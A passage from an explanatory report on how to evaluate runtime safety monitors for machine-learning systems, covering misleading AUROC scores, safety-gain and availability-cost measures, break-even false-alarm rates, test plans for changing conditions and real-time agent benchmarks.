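A monitor can also get a high AUROC by tracking something trivial, such as how long a run lasts. In one set of robot experiments in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failed run continued until time ran out at step 220, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. One real monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 when the researchers limited it to an early part of each run, where guessing would give 0.5. Task difficulty can inflate AUROC too, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends also reporting a score that compares good and bad runs of the same task.

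### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring what happens to the whole system instead of how often the monitor is right. An engineer defines two scores for what follows each prediction, one for safety and one for progress with the task, and then describes the monitor with three averages. The last two columns of the table give results from the paper's driving experiment.

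| Measure | Definition | Counting wrong images | Counting accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Safety with the monitor minus safety without it | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | Safety with perfect perception minus safety with the monitor | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | Progress without the monitor minus progress with it | 0.065 | 0.800 |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor, so together they show what share of it the monitor removes.

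In one experiment, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a simulated car in 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It caught about three quarters of the images in which the pedestrian detector was wrong and needlessly rejected few others. But it prevented only about four of the eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time.

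The loss is so large partly because the simulated car never resumed driving after an emergency stop. Each run had 220 steps, so a single false alarm near the start lost almost the whole run. A car that could resume would lose less, and the engineer has to account for such facts in the scores.

In another experiment, a monitor checked emergency landing zones for a drone. It removed 80% of the hazard when the researchers counted the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when they scored the zone where the drone would land. The first measure ignored that rejecting a good zone can be dangerous if no other safe zone is available.

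Later researchers have used the three measures for other monitors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to driving perception. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Three monitors together caught almost half of these errors but also rejected good results on 31% of all the images. The researchers consider the remaining availability too low for safety-critical use.

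They also degraded the images at three levels of severity. The next table shows results for one monitor that compares image properties such as brightness with those of the training images. Each figure is a share of all images.

| Degradation | Network wrong | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24% | 9% | 31% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 20% | 59% |
| Fog, severe | 29% | 28% | 67% |
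| Frosted blur, mild | 27% | 5% | 14% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 6% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, severe | 41% | 28% | 43% |
| Random noise, mild | 32% | 32% | 68% |

When blur increased from mild to medium, the network made many more errors, but the monitor hardly reacted. Testing only severe blur would have missed this. With noise, the monitor caught every error by rejecting almost every image, which leaves the aircraft without a runway position. Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates for such images because the images are rare in practice, but that argument is weaker where conditions change often. The tests also used separate still images, so they measured the size of a change but not its speed or duration.

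### Whether acting on the alarm helps

An alarm is useful only if the response to it improves on doing nothing. To measure this, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of simulated robot arms at regular points in each run. They restarted from the same point many times, either letting the robot continue or making it back off and try again. For one robot controller, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. When backing off was also an option, 34 of the 66 contained a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded.

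These chances passed early. The median last chance came at step 44 when the robot continued and step 64 when it backed off, but a monitor that checked for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Randomly timed alarms were also usually late, so a fair test needs to compare the monitor with them.

The researchers then calculated how many false alarms this monitor could afford if each alarm ended the attempt and started a new one. The controller failed in 13.7% of runs, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. Catching one saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets in their cost model. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, because it threw away a run that would have succeeded. The break-even rate of false alarms on successful runs is

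(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would help the robot only if its rate were no higher than about 3%. The monitor's rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it.

This result depends on how serious a failure is. All the failures were timeouts, which waste time but injure nobody. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the monitor's early stops prevented that damage, then by the same reasoning a false-alarm rate of up to about 11% would be acceptable, and the monitor would be worth using.

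For software agents, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without a monitor, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. Intervention raises the success rate if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In one study, a failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on its warnings lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. On simulated household tasks, intervention rescued 12% of the tasks that would have failed (*r*) and spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded (*d*), so it should help only if more than 82% of tasks fail without it. About 89% did, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The researchers suggest estimating *r* and *d* on 50 tasks before using a monitor, but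 only five or six of 50 household tasks would succeed without intervention, so the estimate of *d* would be rough.

### A test plan for changing conditions

A test should vary the size, speed and duration of a change separately, because a monitor can cope with one and fail on another. For the warehouse robot, whose normal stopping distance is 0.5 m, the plan could be:

| Pattern | Example | What to vary | Weakness it can expose |
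|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | The robot drives onto a slippery floor | Stopping distance of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.1 m | Harm before the alarm |
| Slow drift | The brakes wear | The same increase over an hour, a week or three months | Recalibration that accepts unsafe behaviour as normal |
| Brief disturbance | Water leaks across an aisle | 5 seconds, 1 minute or 10 minutes | The change ends before the monitor has enough evidence |
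| Return | The floor dries | After a minute, an hour or a day | The robot stays slow, or keeps margins learned on the wet floor |

Counting false alarms also requires long runs without any change. Changes should start early in some runs and late in others, since some monitors react more slowly after a long calm period. The main tests of the betting monitors described earlier covered only changes that lasted from the first step to the last.

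The number of tests needed depends on the claim the engineer wants to make. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of changes of one kind takes 59 independent trials without a miss. Showing with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a false alarm. Testing changes of three sizes, three speeds and three durations means 27 combinations. At 59 trials each, that is almost 1,600 trials, which is practical only in simulation. Field tests can then repeat the most dangerous combinations.

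Some conditions have to stay out of calibration. An engineer who sets the alarm threshold using runs on one wet floor should test on a different floor and not adjust the threshold afterwards. Dario and colleagues used different runways for training and testing because pictures of the same runway are too similar. In the robot-arm study, one type of monitor had a target false alarm rate of 5% but reached 26.5% on tasks kept out of its calibration.

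Artificial faults can also be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that monitors trained on healthy runs ranked natural failures no better than chance unless recalibrated. A simple check that the agent had finished its task caught all seven runs that had silently stopped early.

Response time should be measured from the physical event until the response has taken effect. For the robot, this means recording when its wheels reach the wet floor, when a reading first reflects this, when the alarm sounds, when the brakes act and when the robot has slowed to a safe speed. A test that ended when the software recognised the emergency would have left out the one-second pause in the Tempe crash. For a shopping agent, the last time to record is when the shop refuses or cancels the payment.

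Every test should compare the monitor with simple alternatives, such as no monitor, a timer, and random alarms at the same rate as the monitor's. For one robot-arm controller, a timer that stopped every run still going at step 168 did better than the monitor designed to detect lack of progress.

### Benchmarks that keep moving while the agent thinks

Several benchmarks for language-model agents already contain changing environments. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 1,120 scenarios set in simulated smartphone apps. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, so messages can arrive and deadlines can pass. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

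GPT-5, an older model, completed none of the time-sensitive tasks at its high reasoning setting. When the researchers removed the delay caused by generating text, it completed 34% of them.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 web tasks and games, such as a live auction. The best success rate was 44% when the environment advanced in real time. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70% of tasks when the environment waited for it and 14% in real time. It completed 30% in a third setting, where the environment advanced by one second for every 64 tokens (short pieces of text) the model generated. This setting removes the effect of differences in computer speed but still penalises long reasoning.

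These benchmarks and the real-time games of Wen and colleagues score agents, not monitors. Gaia2 includes a program that checks every action that changes something, and the program agreed with human labels in 98% of 450 test runs. But it compares the agent's actions with a correct solution written in advance, which a monitor in operation doesn't have.

Researchers could adapt these environments instead of building new ones, but they would need to add rules for the agent to obey, record when each violation becomes unavoidable, and run the monitor on the same clock as the agent. At 64 tokens per second, a monitor that writes 128 tokens before each verdict would deliver it two seconds late. Gaia2 can already inject tool failures and irrelevant messages, which could serve as brief disturbances.

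Few studies cover this area. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence about a system stays valid over time, while 105 dealt mainly with behaviour such as task success. One person chose the papers, and the counts don't measure their quality.

### What simulations, field trials and incident reports can establish

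A simulation can repeat the same moment with and without the monitor, which is the most direct way to find out what the monitor changed. The engineer also knows the true position of every object and can create dangerous changes without hurting anyone. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. However, a simulated floor may be more or less slippery than a real one, and real surroundings contain threats that nobody thought to simulate.

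Field trials include real sensors, network delays and people who react to the robot. They provide the best data on false alarms and lost availability, which accumulate quickly, but much less information about missed violations. If a violation occurs once every 100 hours, a 1,000-hour trial will contain about ten, and people may also overlook some of the ones the monitor misses. Engineers therefore have to record the sensor data and label it later.

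Incident reports can reveal failures that neither kind of test included, and they often describe every step from the first observation to the failed response. Engineers can't calculate a failure rate from them, because they seldom include the number of hours of safe operation or the number of accidents the monitor prevented. One report is enough to show that a failure is possible, and engineers can use it to design a new test. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, especially for a system with few hours in service.

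### When a monitor is unfit for a rate of change

A monitor is unfit to protect against a change if the danger can grow past the available safety margin before the response takes effect. Suppose the warehouse robot always keeps 0.2 m more clearance than it needs. Its model monitor takes up to ten minutes to detect a longer stopping distance, and the robot needs two more minutes to receive and apply a lower speed limit. The stopping distance can then safely grow by at most

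0.2 m / 12 minutes ≈ 1.7 cm per minute

Brakes wear far more slowly than that, so the monitor may be adequate for brake wear. The new floor coating adds 0.3 m to the stopping distance at once, which already exceeds the margin, and no statistical monitor can collect enough evidence in time. The robot would need a larger margin, or a low-speed brake test before it enters a newly coated aisle.

A change that comes and goes every five minutes is also too fast for this monitor, which may never detect it. Conditions on the floor are also changing too fast if they change again before engineers finish recalibrating, because each new calibration would already be out of date.

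The monitor is also unfit if its false alarms do more harm than its correct alarms prevent, or if operators have started to ignore it. These problems can appear under the new conditions even if they were absent before, as with the runway monitor that rejected almost every noisy image. Testers should therefore write down the limits before the tests begin, or they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the monitor achieves.

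A rate of change should count as outside the monitor's limits until someone has tested the monitor at that rate. Mirto and colleagues recommend listing in advance the changes after which earlier evidence no longer counts. For the warehouse robot, the list might include a new camera, a new version of the driving software and any floor on which the robot has not yet made a test stop.
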